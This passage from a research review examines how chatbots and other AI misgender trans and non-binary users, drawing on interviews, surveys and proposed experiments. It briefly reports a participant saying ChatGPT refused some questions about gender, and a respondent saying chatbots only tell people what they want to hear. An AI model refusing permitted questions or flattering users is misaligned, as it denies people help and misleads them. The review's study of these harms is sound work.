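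These advantages have limits. The chat is no longer private when the user sends the chatbot's text to an employer. A correction helps only if the chatbot keeps to it. One ChatGPT user interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* complained, about writing tasks in general, that "it apologizes, but keeps giving the same answer". The user can write to the company, but no particular person made the mistake, whereas a colleague who kept repeating one would eventually have to explain themselves to a manager. People may also see a computer's output as more objective than a stranger's impression, and a product can misgender the same person every day.

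Trans people have discussed these points in interviews about automatic gender recognition, software that classifies a face, body or voice as male or female. Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender is personal*, describe an advertising screen in a Norwegian pizzeria that used this software to show women ads for salad and men ads for meat. Customers found out when the software crashed and its code appeared on the screen. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), the same researchers interviewed 13 trans people, three of whom worked in technology, and asked them to imagine such a system getting their gender wrong.

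Seven participants expected misgendering by a machine to be worse than misgendering by a person, three expected it to be about the same, and three expected it to be better. The paper is inconsistent about one trans feminine participant, listing her both among those who would mind it less from a machine and among those who would mind it more. It also calls her "he" at one point, apparently by accident, although its table gives her pronouns as she/her and they/them.

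Those who expected a machine to be worse gave different reasons. One participant said he would feel worse if software had examined everything about him and still got it wrong, because "computers are said to be a lot smarter than people". Another said the error would hurt more because it came from "a more precise mathematical analysis of me". A third knew that software carries its developers' biases, but this made the error worse for him because it meant many people had built it into an expensive product.

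A non-binary technologist was more tolerant of mistakes by humans than by machines because "people you can correct". They called misgendering "death by a thousand paper cuts" and saw no reason for machines to add more. A bigender participant expected the extra misgendering to increase trans people's dysphoria.

The participants who expected no difference between being misgendered by a machine and by a person thought machines were as subjective as people, and one pointed out that a person is ultimately responsible for the design. A trans woman who worked in technology expected to mind less when a machine did it. She would think "Oh, this machine is stupid" and judge its designers. The other two technologists expected to mind more, so knowing how such systems work may not make their mistakes easy to dismiss.

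Some of these reasons apply to chatbots better than others. The camera's guess is based on a person's body. One participant said that when strangers misgender him, he wonders which feature led them to do it, and he wears longer clothes or leans forward to hide his chest. A chatbot given only text can't have based its guess on anyone's chest or jaw, but one that describes an uploaded photograph might seem to have done so. Users can also see a chatbot's mistake and object to it, which the pizzeria's screen did not allow.

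The worry about adding to an existing burden still applies. Five participants also said that technology, especially online spaces, gave them more control over how others saw their gender. Someone who goes online partly to get away from misgendering may be more disappointed when it happens there, and may find it harder to dismiss.

The interviews mostly record how people imagined they would feel if a machine misgendered them, and people can misjudge how strongly something will affect them. Nine of the 13 had used facial recognition, but that doesn't mean it had misgendered them.

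### Guesses that users have to look for

X, formerly Twitter, infers a gender for users who haven't stated one, partly to target advertising. For *A little bird told me your gender* (2021), Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues had 109 Twitter users look up the gender on their account. It was wrong for 21 of them, including three of the four non-binary users in the paper's table. Citing earlier work, the researchers write that misgendering may make people feel rejected and lower their self-esteem. Their own five questions covered identity, pronouns and accuracy, and they suggest that interviews could establish how misgendered users felt.

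Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025), in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, came closer to measuring a reaction. They surveyed 1,523 X users in November 2023 and asked those who had never given X their gender to log in and check which one it had assigned them. X had assigned the wrong gender to 34 of the 86 people (40 per cent) whose gender expression the study classed as non-cisgender. The rate for everyone else was 6 to 8 per cent, depending on which of the paper's inconsistent counts is right.

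Misgendered users were less happy with X's policies. Compared with users whom X had classified correctly, they had 68 per cent lower odds of giving a more favourable answer about being unable to remove the gender from their account, and 37 per cent lower odds on whether the site should assume anyone's gender at all. The analysis controlled for sex, sexual orientation and age, but doesn't list gender identity or expression among its predictors. X misgenders trans and non-binary users more often, and they might object to the policies even when X classifies them correctly, so the link could arise even if being misgendered changed nobody's opinion.

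People can also dislike a policy without being distressed by it. Some of the comments about emotional harm came from people who hadn't experienced it. One wrote "I'm not transgender so this doesn't bother me", then imagined what it would be like for a transgender person. Others objected to the loss of privacy or were surprised that X guessed at all.

Their surprise is understandable, because users on a computer had to go through several menus and enter a password to find the assigned gender, and the researchers found no way to see it in the mobile app. A hidden guess can change which advertisements a person sees for years without upsetting them, but users can see a wrong pronoun in a chatbot's reply.

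### Harms that people foresee

Surveys about language software have also tended to ask people what harms they anticipate. Dev and colleagues had 19 non-binary people try out three kinds of program: one that picks out names in a text, one that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and one that translates. For each program, at least 16 of the 19 could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people, and they rated the harms of translation as the most severe.

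Many of their examples were practical. Software that screens CVs might discard an applicant because it doesn't recognise their chosen name as a name. A program that draws up leases might fill in "he" or "she" for a tenant who uses "they", so that the tenant has to sign a document that misgenders them. Someone might lose a job or a flat this way without feeling hurt by the software, or even knowing it was involved.

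The survey is good evidence that non-binary people who know about AI expect it to misgender them. Some respondents also described harms they had experienced, but the researchers didn't measure how upset anyone was. All but two of the respondents were white, and people who worry about the subject were probably more likely to answer an unpaid survey about it.

Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, took a similar approach to image generators, surveying people who weren't cisgender and who knew something about AI. Respondents were particularly concerned about misrepresentation and about images that encourage harmful beliefs and behaviour. They had grounds for concern, since in a hand-labelled set of 984 images, 12 per cent of those generated for trans identities contained real or implied nudity, significantly more than for prompts like "a woman" that didn't mention being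 trans. Such images can harm trans people who have never used an image generator, because they influence what others believe about them.

### Reactions to ChatGPT's stories

*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* asked people about a chatbot they already used. The researchers had ChatGPT write stories about someone buying a car, getting through college, applying for jobs or simply having experiences. Each prompt called the character a man, a woman, a non-binary person or just "a person". The researchers ran each of the 16 prompts ten times, producing 40 stories for each kind of character.

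| Character in the prompt | Pronouns | Typical goals | Typical difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary person | they | Promoting inclusion, expressing their true self | Being misgendered, discrimination |
| Woman | she | Academic success | Lack of money, coping with rejection |
| Man | he | Finding a job, leadership | Unemployment, rejection emails |
| "A person" | she in 22 stories, he in 15, none in 3 | Personal growth, independence | Rejection, negotiating a deal |

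In one story, a non-binary character explains that "my car choice reflects my values". But the stories were similar in some ways. The word "resilience", which can sound patronising in a story about buying a car, came up 21 times for non-binary characters and 27 times for women.

The researchers then interviewed 25 people over Zoom: nine non-binary or trans people, eight cisgender women and eight cisgender men. Each participant read stories that the free version of ChatGPT 3.5 had produced in February 2024, and saw all four versions of the job applications together.

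The stories about non-binary characters often frustrated non-binary and trans participants. One called the stories "condescending" and took the message to be "I'm non-binary, but I'm as good as a man or a woman". Another found the text "depersonalizing" because it turned the character into "an object of struggle". A third worried more that other readers might decide trans people are overly sensitive. A fourth thought the writing was inauthentic but not necessarily offensive.

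Cisgender participants noticed the same pattern. One man said the emphasis was "way more on the non-binary part" than on buying the car, and a woman objected that non-binary people are "not a mythical creature". Most of the women did not find the stories offensive, though some felt unqualified to judge. Two of the men saw nothing wrong with the stories.

Leaving the identity out didn't satisfy everyone either. Some non-binary and trans participants liked the stories about "a person", but three were offended by their lack of diversity. One of them said ChatGPT "would never give a trans character unless explicitly asked for it". A story in which a non-binary character buys a car because the old one broke down might address both complaints.

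The researchers found that ChatGPT consistently used "they" for non-binary characters, although some of the women noticed inconsistent pronouns for one called Taylor. The reactions to the stories are therefore mostly about stereotypes. Participants' accounts of their own use of ChatGPT are better evidence on misgendering. One, who had an androgynous name, said that "it kept substituting random women's names for mine". Another thought ChatGPT became passive-aggressive once it recognised that they were non-binary, and said it refused to answer some questions about gender. The paper describes each incident in a sentence and doesn't report how either person felt at the time.

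The participant whose name ChatGPT replaced also gave much of the study's strongest criticism, including the word "depersonalizing". The earlier misgendering may have made the stereotypes more upsetting, or this person may be quick to notice both. We can't tell which from one participant, but a larger study could test whether people react more strongly to a chatbot's stereotypes if it has already misgendered them.

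Before and after the interview, the participants also rated how much they trusted language models' performance (reliability and competence) and morality (whether the models seem benevolent, transparent and ethical). Men gave higher ratings on both. Non-binary and trans participants trusted the models' performance more than women did, but trusted their morality about as little as women did.

Someone could plausibly rely on a chatbot to improve a cover letter and still expect it to be prejudiced. But the groups were tiny, and people with more experience of AI also trusted the models more, while those who knew more about the models' biases trusted them less. The researchers tried to recruit men and women with backgrounds similar to those of the non-binary participants, but they analysed gender, experience and knowledge of bias separately, so any remaining imbalance in experience or knowledge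 could explain some of the difference between the groups.

Trust fell during the interviews, but the study can't establish why. Participants read stereotyped stories, and the interviewer also asked whether the text could be harmful and whether they would recommend ChatGPT to help with a medical diagnosis, which 17 of the 25 were reluctant to do. The researchers suggest that thinking hard about the subject may have lowered trust, or that participants may have given the answers they thought the interviewer wanted. To isolate the effect of the stories, the researchers would have needed a second group who had the same interview about stories without stereotypes. The drop in trust was largest among people with a medium knowledge of bias, and there was little change among those who knew very little or a great deal.

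Everyone in the study used ChatGPT at least once a week, so the interviews left out people who had already given up on it. If those people had the strongest reactions, the interviews understate how upsetting such responses can be. Participants also read stories about invented characters instead of talking to the chatbot themselves, and ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old.

### Voices that speak for the user

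Some people who can't rely on their own speech use a device that reads their typed words aloud in a synthetic voice. The device speaks for its user rather than to or about them, so a voice that sounds like a woman's may lead listeners to misgender a non-binary speaker.

Weinberg, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, surveyed 53 people who use such devices. The eight non-binary respondents rated their satisfaction with their voice at 2.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for men and women. They also rated other people's reactions to the voice about a point lower than men and women did. One said the available voices were very feminine, very masculine or children's. Another had settled for a child's voice as the best option, although people gave them "a hard time" about it.

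A voice can also misrepresent someone in ways unrelated to gender. Respondents born outside the United States were less satisfied than those born there by almost the same margin (2.70 against 3.58), and several complained that no voice had their accent. A non-binary Australian had recorded a custom voice that sounded so American that it made them "viscerally uncomfortable". Some of the discomfort of being misgendered by a machine may be a more general reaction to technology that gets a person wrong. One non-binary respondent, though, rather liked the idea of a voice that confused people about their gender.

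Hope, Francis and colleagues (2026), in *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency*, asked three non-binary device users open questions, then repeated them a week later in case the participants had more to add. One answer was "I chose a voice based on intelligibility and not identity". Another described the device's voice as "Better than my mouth voice and still badly". These users kept a voice that fitted them poorly because they needed people to understand them. Similarly, a trans person who keeps using a chatbot may still mind how it refers to them.

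A chatbot is usually less personal than a speech device, which its user may carry all day and come to see as part of their body. A chatbot is most like a speech device when it writes in the user's name. If a trans woman asks for a cover letter and the draft calls her a "family man", the chatbot has misgendered her in her own voice, and an employer may take the description as hers.

### Measuring dysphoria after a chatbot's mistake

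None of these studies measured dysphoria before and after a chatbot misgendered someone, and a single account like the post on OpenAI's forum can't isolate the chatbot's effect.

An experiment could test whether being misgendered by a chatbot causes dysphoria. Trans and non-binary volunteers would tell a chatbot their name and pronouns and ask it for a short biography. The researchers would randomly give a third of them a biography with the right pronouns, a third one with the wrong pronouns, and a third one with the right pronouns but a different mistake, such as the wrong home town. Any error about oneself can be irritating, so if the wrong pronouns raised dysphoria more than the wrong home town did, irritation at errors in general couldn't explain the difference.

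Researchers could use the same experiment to compare machines with people by telling half of each group that a human assistant had written the biography. The text would be identical, so any difference in how much the wrong pronouns hurt would come from what participants believed about the writer.

Participants would rate their dysphoria just before reading, just afterwards and the next evening. They would rate their mood separately, and the dysphoria questions would distinguish distress over their body from distress over how others see them.

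The experiment would have to be much larger than the studies so far. Suppose a chatbot's mistake raised dysphoria by 0.33 points, the same-day difference in the diary study by Doyle and colleagues, and the standard deviation of people's scores was 1.3 (an invented figure). The effect, *d*, would then be 0.33/1.3, or about 0.25 standard deviations. A common rule of thumb is that an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference between two groups requires 16/*d*² people in each, or about 250 here. Adjusting for the first rating would roughly halve that number if the ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.7. An effect half as large would require four times as many people.

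Researchers would have to warn participants that the chatbot might misgender them. The warning could reduce the distress, and the people most easily hurt would probably decline to take part, so the experiment might find a smaller effect than users ordinarily experience. But the warning could also make some participants watch for the wrong pronoun and react to it more strongly.

Another design would let researchers study the effects without deliberately misgendering anyone. They would give half of the volunteers software that corrects gendered words before they see a reply, leave the other half with their usual chatbot, and have everyone rate their dysphoria each evening for several weeks. With permission, the researchers could also read the conversations and count the mistakes, so the count wouldn't depend on who notices or remembers them. Many volunteers who use a chatbot in English might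 go weeks without seeing a mistake, so researchers would probably learn more from people who use one in French or Hebrew.

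## Whether misgendering drives trans people away from chatbots

Trans and non-binary people in the United States are less positive about AI than other people, and trans people may use chatbots a little less. Neither finding shows that misgendering discourages them from using chatbots, since people avoid AI for many reasons and some who dislike it still use it every day.

### Attitudes to AI

The best evidence on attitudes is a survey of 742 people by Oliver Haimson and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They combined a nationally representative American sample with extra trans, non-binary, disabled and racial minority participants (Haimson, 2025, *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*). They asked whether people viewed AI positively, believed it would improve their lives or work, and expected to use it.

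Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025), a summary by a Michigan publisher, gives average scores on a seven-point scale:

- 5.32 for men
- 4.96 for women
- 4.12 for trans people
- 3.84 for non-binary people

Trans people scored 1.20 points below men and 0.84 below women, and non-binary people scored 1.48 below men and 1.12 below women. The gap between men and women was only 0.36. Whether these gaps are large depends on how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points (an invented figure), trans people would be 0.8 standard deviations below men, conventionally considered a large effect, and non-binary people about 1.0 below. Even then, roughly one in six non-binary people would be more positive than the average man.

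Trans and non-binary people were much less enthusiastic than everyone else, but if the scale ran from 1 to 7, both groups' averages were close to the neutral midpoint of 4.

The questions were about AI in general, including software that screens job applicants and facial recognition. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists facial recognition that misgenders trans people among the harms that may explain the distrust. Misgendering could therefore have lowered the scores even if no chatbot was involved.

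Misgendering may not have driven trans people away from chatbots, since the results for race show that people don't always dislike AI that is biased against them. Black participants were more positive about AI than white participants, although researchers have extensively documented racial bias in AI systems. Haimson suggests this may reflect a pragmatic or hopeful openness to the technology.

Disabled participants were also more negative than others, especially those who were neurodivergent or had a mental health condition. Trans people report far more psychological distress than the general population, so mental health conditions might explain some of the gap between trans and other participants. Thumbwind reports that the differences remained after adjustments for income, education and exposure to technology, but doesn't list disability among them.

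Haimson's explanation is broader than misgendering. In The Advocate's *Can queer and trans folks trust AI?*, he says that AI works by putting things into categories, whereas non-binary identity is about "rejecting being put into these boxes". That could explain why non-binary people scored lowest, and it would apply even to those no machine has misgendered. He also mentions that employers and hospitals may use AI on people who haven't consented to it. The survey didn't test these interpretations. But the distrust seems to exist independently of the survey's questions. In his team's earlier study of what trans people thought of augmented reality, participants kept bringing up AI without being asked.

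A larger survey had similar results. LGBT Tech (2025), an American advocacy organisation, questioned 1,286 LGBTQ+ adults with the polling group Data for Progress. *Bias, Privacy, and Promise* describes concern about AI as widespread, especially among trans respondents, but adds that LGBTQ+ communities "are not rejecting AI outright". In the following year's edition, LGBT Tech (2026) found that trans respondents were among the least likely to use AI services or to believe that AI would benefit them. "AI services" covers more than chatbots, and "among the least likely" could mean a wide or narrow gap.

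### Use of chatbots

Hobbs and colleagues ran a much smaller survey, but it was specifically about chatbots. In August and September 2026, they recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A hundred people completed the survey. The researchers discarded 21 responses that looked automated or careless and six that were mostly not in English. Of the 73 remaining respondents, 21 were trans, 40 were LGBTQ+ but not trans, and 12 were neither.

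| Group | Used a chatbot at least daily | Felt positive about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Trans (21 people) | 61.9% (41 to 79) | 33.3% (17 to 55) |
| Other LGBTQ+ (40) | 75.0% (60 to 86) | 72.5% (57 to 84) |
| Everyone else (12) | 83.3% (55 to 95) | 83.3% (55 to 95) |

The brackets contain 95 per cent Wilson intervals, which show how uncertain a percentage from a small sample is. If a share *s* of *n* people gives an answer, the interval includes every true share *p* that differs from *s* by at most 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Seven of the 21 trans respondents felt positive, which is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about one in six to just over half.

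Even so, the difference in feelings between trans and other LGBTQ+ respondents is too large to put down to chance, at 39 percentage points with a 95 per cent interval of about 13 to 59. Daily use is only 13 points lower among trans respondents, with an interval from 37 points lower to 10 points higher. The survey is therefore decent evidence that trans people like chatbots less, but weak evidence that they use them less often.

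At least six of the 21 people in the trans group also used a chatbot every day without feeling positive about chatbots, since 13 used one at least daily and only seven felt positive. Some may need them for work, and others may find them handy. In the interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, trans and non-binary users similarly trusted ChatGPT's competence more than its morals.

Hobbs and colleagues also asked whether people had ever turned to a chatbot in 15 situations, five each about mental health, gender or sexual health, and relationships. The paper describes 17.8 per cent as the share of the 21 trans respondents who had done so in at least one situation. But that isn't a whole number of people, and the figure fits an average across the 15 situations much better. If so, the average trans respondent had used a chatbot in between two and three situations, compared with between four and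 five (29.4 per cent) for respondents who were neither trans nor LGBTQ+.

Using a statistical model, the researchers then estimated that, among new respondents, a trans person would be 5.0 percentage points less likely than a non-trans person to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The 95 per cent credible interval, which under the model has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true gap, ran from 12.4 points less likely to 2.5 points more likely.

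Comparing people who used chatbots equally often in general roughly halved the gap, to 2.6 points. When the comparison was only with other LGBTQ+ people, this adjustment reduced the gap from 2.8 points to 0.8, which is close to zero. The same adjustment barely changed the gap between LGBTQ+ and non-LGBTQ+ people, which went from 8.5 points to 8.0.

Adjusting for how often people use ChatGPT doesn't show that half of the trans gap was spurious. If misgendering makes a trans man use ChatGPT less for everything, from recipes to relationship advice, then comparing him with people who use it equally rarely removes the effect in question. The adjustment does suggest that trans people don't avoid chatbots for personal advice much more than they avoid them in general.

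The results for single topics are even less certain. Trans respondents were about as likely as others to have asked a chatbot about gender-affirming care (the estimate was 2.5 points higher, with an interval from 5.9 points lower to 18.1 points higher). This could mean they feel comfortable raising the subject. But trans people have much more reason to ask about it than cisgender people do, so similar use might also mean that many hold back.

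Where respondents lived also complicates the comparison. After the first round of recruitment produced too few trans participants, the researchers ran a second round restricted to trans people in the United States who did not identify as non-binary. This round supplied 20 of the 73 respondents, probably including nearly all the trans respondents. Most of the others lived outside the United States, including 12 in South Africa and eight in the United Kingdom. If Americans are less keen on chatbots than people in those countries, that difference explains part of the trans gap.

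Adjusting for US residence reduced the trans gap in the 15 situations from 5.0 points to 3.1, but among US residents alone the estimated gap was 6.5 points. Both intervals include zero, and the sample is too small to say which estimate is better. The percentages for daily use and positive feelings are not adjusted for country.

The second round also left out non-binary people, the group in which Haimson's team had found the most negative attitudes. They are also easier to misgender, so if misgendering does put people off chatbots, a sample of mostly trans men and women might understate the effect.

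### The reasons people give

Some respondents explained why they would not use a chatbot in a given situation. Many preferred to ask friends, relatives or a partner, and some trusted doctors or established websites more when a mistake could affect their health. Others expected a chatbot to flatter them. A bisexual, non-binary respondent said it "only tells you what you want to hear" and that this could be dangerous. Several worried that relying on AI would harm their ability to think.

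Some LGBTQ+ respondents had privacy concerns that others may not share. One man who otherwise felt positive about chatbots would not discuss his gender or sexual orientation with one because he was afraid the government might use it to track trans people. He called the idea "conspiracy stuff" but still tried not to leave a record. LGBT Tech's 2026 survey also found growing concern about data that could out or endanger people. Getting this man's pronouns right would not ease his fear, and he might worry more if a chatbot remembered them.

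Thirteen respondents had negative views of AI, and six of them rejected it altogether rather than objecting to a particular product or experience. Very negative views were concentrated among trans respondents. Five of the 60 LGBTQ+ respondents and five of the 21 trans respondents held them, so at least four of those five LGBTQ+ respondents were trans.

Only two respondents explicitly gave social bias in the models as a reason for not using them, and the paper reports nobody who named misgendering. One of the two, a non-binary person, also mentioned privacy, made-up facts, the lack of a human body, harm to people's thinking and a general feeling of disgust, so they might have avoided the models even without the bias. Other respondents preferred chatbots because they expected less prejudice from them than from people nearby.

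None of these answers mentions misgendering, which suggests it isn't a leading reason for avoiding chatbots but doesn't show that it is a rare one. Even if the researchers had asked all 21 trans respondents directly and none had named misgendering, the true share could still be as high as 13 per cent, because a sample of 21 would miss a reason that common about one time in 20.

The survey also had no direct question about whether misgendering drove people away from chatbots. For each situation, respondents first said whether they had ever turned to a chatbot for that kind of advice. Those who answered no were asked whether they would consider it and, if not, why. Those who answered yes were asked what had led them to it and how they felt about the reply. A trans woman who once asked a chatbot about her anxiety, was called "he", and never asked again would answer yes and be counted as a user.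 She could complain about the pronoun when describing the reply, but the survey had no question about whether she had stopped.

### Artists who refuse AI

Some queer people refuse to use generative AI for reasons that have little to do with how it treats them. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. Ten were trans, non-binary, genderqueer or gender non-conforming. Of all 15, eight never used generative AI, six rarely used it, and one used it sometimes. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it.

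The participants' main objection was that companies had trained models on artists' work without permission. One participant had stopped putting their art online and now shared it only in person. Another, an illustrator, said they had deliberately chosen not to use AI for this reason. Many also worried about jobs, although only one of the 15 made a living mainly from art. They were mostly concerned for other artists, and they saw refusing AI as a way of supporting them.

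One participant, a fan fiction writer and embroiderer, had used a language model once to explain a technical concept. She felt guilty afterwards and described it as "almost a type of betrayal to my values". Nothing in her account suggests that the explanation was bad or that the model misgendered her. In usage data alone, she would look much like a user who tried a chatbot and rarely returned because it misgendered them.

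The interviews were about art, so misgendering was less likely to come up than in interviews about everyday chatbot use. The recruitment material invited people with positive or negative attitudes, but most respondents were critical. The study can't show how many trans people avoid AI on principle, but it does show that a trans person's refusal may be political or ethical. The objections these artists raised would remain even if models never misgendered anyone. For some, even asking artists' permission wouldn't be enough. One thought consent would make AI "a lot more ethical" but still worried that people might use the resulting models to make images that degrade others.

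### The comparison with health care

The strongest reason to suspect that misgendering could drive trans people away from chatbots comes from medicine. In the 2015 US Transgender Survey, 23 per cent of respondents said that in the past year they had not seen a doctor when they needed to because they feared mistreatment as a trans person. Of those who had seen a health care provider that year, 33 per cent reported at least one bad experience related to being trans. Minority stress theory predicts this kind of avoidance in people who have learned to expect rejection.

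The same could happen with chatbots. If a chatbot calls a trans man "she" whenever he asks it to write about him, he may expect it to do so again and write the text himself. If he avoids doctors despite the risk to his health, he might easily give up a tool that only saves him time.

However, the mistreatment in the survey covers much more than a wrong pronoun. A doctor can refuse treatment, ask intrusive questions or handle a patient roughly, and the patient may have to undress and can't easily walk out. Changing doctors can take months, and there may be only one clinic in town. A chatbot user can simply close the window, which makes quitting easy but also leaves the user with less to fear from trying again, correcting the chatbot or switching to another one.

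The 23 per cent also measures fear of mistreatment, so it includes people who stayed away because of what had happened to a friend or what they had read. It doesn't show that mistreatment at one appointment made people miss the next. The question also named fear of mistreatment as the reason, whereas Hobbs and colleagues asked people for their own reasons. People usually agree to a reason more often when a survey offers it, so comparing the 23 per cent with the chatbot survey, where nobody gave misgendering as a reason, would exaggerate the difference between doctors and chatbots.

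Avoiding doctors may increase chatbot use. Some of the people Hobbs and colleagues surveyed asked a chatbot because they couldn't get or afford professional help. A trans woman who no longer trusts her clinic might do the same, and put up with a wrong pronoun because the alternative is worse. Trans people's overall use could therefore stay fairly high even if misgendering drove some of them away.

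The health care evidence therefore makes it plausible that misgendering drives some people away from chatbots, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

### Leaving and never starting

Trans people can be less likely than others to use chatbots even if misgendering makes nobody leave. Suppose that 90 of 100 cisgender people and 80 of 100 trans people have tried a chatbot, and that one in ten of those in each group later stops using it. That leaves 81 cisgender users and 72 trans users, a gap of nine points, although both groups left at the same rate.

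In the survey by Hobbs and colleagues, the clearest sign of reluctance was among people who had not used a chatbot in a given situation. In this group, trans respondents were 8.0 points less willing to consider it than non-trans respondents, with an interval from 16.5 points less willing to 1.0 point more willing. Comparing people with similar overall use hardly changed the gap. Some of these respondents may have had bad experiences with a chatbot on other topics, but the survey can't distinguish them from people who had never wanted to ask.

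Misgendering could also put off people who have never used a chatbot. A non-binary person might read about the problem, or remember a camera that classified them as a man, and decide not to try a chatbot. If so, reducing misgendering would help only once these people heard about it, whereas someone who left after a bad conversation might notice the improvement on their next visit.

Users who stay may still change how they use the chatbot, for example by correcting it, adding their pronouns to its instructions, or no longer asking it to write about them. Hobbs and colleagues cite *Misgendering as Breakdown in Human-Machine Communication* (2026), a study of how users of companion chatbots experience and repair misgendering. Ma (2026) examined what members of a Reddit forum wrote about negotiating their identities with chatbots. The forum is for Character.AI, a service where people chat with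 invented personas, so it is better suited to finding users who stay and argue than those who have left.

The user who posted *GPT keeps misgendering me* is closer to leaving and blames the misgendering, but also complains that ChatGPT had begun to speak as a male and sometimes changed its style completely mid-conversation. The product may have changed after the first two months, and the user might have lost interest in such an erratic chatbot even if it had kept their gender right.

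### How a study could show cause

Simply comparing users whom a chatbot has misgendered with users whom it hasn't could give the wrong answer. Suppose Noa writes to a chatbot in Hebrew ten times a day and Dan does so once a week. If the chatbot misgenders both at the same rate, Noa will see about 70 times as many mistakes. Heavy users would then be more likely to have been misgendered, which could make it look as if wrong pronouns kept people coming back.

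Privacy worries could distort the comparison in the other direction. Some respondents in the Hobbs survey hesitated to tell a chatbot that they were LGBTQ+. A chatbot that has to infer a user's gender will probably misgender them more often, and the same worries that keep users from disclosing their gender may make them use chatbots less. Misgendering would then be correlated with lower use even if it bothered nobody.

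Conversation records would help with both problems. Researchers could compare how much a person uses a chatbot in the week after it misgenders them with how much they use it in the week after a similar reply that doesn't. As in the diary studies, this removes stable differences between people. It would miss someone who puts up with 50 mistakes and leaves after the 51st, so researchers would also have to follow people for months and keep a running count of the mistakes.

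A randomised trial would be more convincing. As in a trial of dysphoria, half of the volunteers could use software that corrects gendered words, but the main outcome would be whether people still used the chatbot after three months. Researchers would need to record separately whether people used it for fewer things, since someone might keep using it for spreadsheets but stop discussing their life with it.

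The trial would have to be large, because many users might never see a mistake. Suppose that 15 per cent of volunteers with the software stop using the chatbot, and that a third of those without it see at least one mistake, which raises their chance of stopping by 15 percentage points. The overall rate without the software would then be 20 per cent, only five points higher. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, each group would need about 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people, where *p* is the average rate (0.175) and *d* is the difference (0.05). That is roughly 920 trans people per group, more than 40 times as many as Hobbs and colleagues had in total. Recruiting people who use a chatbot in Hebrew or French would reduce the number.

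Companies could estimate the effect of misgendering on use without running a trial. If an update made a chatbot much worse at Hebrew verb forms for trans users, a company could compare how their activity changed with how cisgender users' activity changed. Suppose the share still active after a month fell from 80 to 70 per cent among trans users and from 80 to 76 per cent among cisgender users. The extra fall of six points would be an estimate of the effect of the added misgendering, provided that nothing else in the update affected the two groups differently. But the company would have to know which users are trans, and the man who tries not to leave a record would have good reason to object to that.

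Whichever design they chose, researchers should contact the people who left. They should ask an open question about why those people stopped before mentioning gender, so that they don't suggest the answer. They could then ask directly about misgendering and about what those people use now.

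## What trans users lose, or avoid, by not using chatbots

If a trans man stops using a chatbot because it keeps calling him "she", he is worse off only if the chatbot would have helped him more than what he does instead. He may ask a friend, join a waiting list or keep the problem to himself.

Many LGBTQ+ young people have turned to chatbots for support. The Trevor Project, the American crisis service, reported in November 2026 that 76 per cent of people in its 2025 national survey had used AI tools. In a second sample, 40 per cent had used a chatbot for mental health support. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* reported a figure of 13 per cent for young Americans in general, but its survey included children as young as 12, and the share was 22 per cent among those aged 18 to 21. The Trevor Project's figures cover LGBTQ+ young people as a whole, so they may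 not hold for trans people.

In the general survey, 93 per cent of those who had asked for such advice found it at least somewhat helpful. People who leave because of misgendering probably lose less than this figure suggests, because the chatbot was less useful to them than to the average user. Advice about loneliness, for example, helps a trans woman less if it calls her a man.

### Support when nobody else is available

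Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*, interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ adults and 13 others in the United States about using chatbots for their mental wellbeing. They recruited on Reddit forums about chatbots and accepted only people who used one at least weekly, so the study left out anyone who had stopped using them. Only one of the 18 gave their gender as transgender, so the results are mostly about gay, lesbian and bisexual people.

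The trans participant's friends had told them they weren't normal, and their parents were against them. After rejections like these, they would ask the chatbot whether anything was wrong with them, and it would reassure them that nothing was. They valued this, but couldn't remember the chatbot ever offering a solution. If they complained about someone's homophobia, it mostly just said it was sorry.

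Other participants described the same mixture of comfort and unhelpful advice. After a gay man's colleagues stopped asking him to lunch, a chatbot suggested that he quit his job and try to improve himself. Fifteen of the 18 LGBTQ+ participants were dissatisfied with how impersonal the replies were, compared with five of the 13 straight participants. The interviews took place before the paper was published in May 2024, so newer chatbots may do better.

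Ten LGBTQ+ participants and no straight participants had used a chatbot to practise social situations. One lesbian participant rehearsed coming out to her brother, with the chatbot playing him. The chatbot reacted kindly, and so did her brother when she came out to him. She still thought it risky to expect a real person to behave like the simulation, and said "I was lucky". Rehearsing an angry reaction as well would have prepared her for more than one outcome.

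### Do chatbots improve anyone's mental health?

Interviews can show that people feel comforted, but not that they get better. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* (Shekarchi, Eleuteri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 sources, only 12 of which provided direct evidence from LGBTQ+ people aged 13 to 24. The table lists the studies from the review that come closest to testing a benefit.

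| Tool | Participants | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALbot, a chatbot for rural LGBTQ+ teenagers (US) | 20 | No significant change in isolation or depressive symptoms after a week | No comparison group |
| Alongside, a school wellness programme with a chatbot (US) | 61, including 11 LGBTQ+ students | Among students with high initial distress, it fell more for LGBTQ+ students | No comparison group, and the chatbot was only one part of the programme |
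| A simulator for practising coming out and speaking up for LGBTQ+ people | 307, not specifically young people | One version raised confidence and empathy | People rated themselves immediately afterwards |
| Purrble, a robot that helps people regulate emotions (UK) | 153 LGBTQ+ young people with thoughts of self-harm, over half of them trans or gender diverse | Less anxiety and depression than in the control group, but no detectable effect on self-harm | It isn't a chatbot |

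The REALbot result is only weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't work. A before-and-after study of *n* people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about √(8/*n*) standard deviations, or 0.63 for 20 people. A smaller improvement could still matter to a lonely teenager, but this study would probably have missed it.

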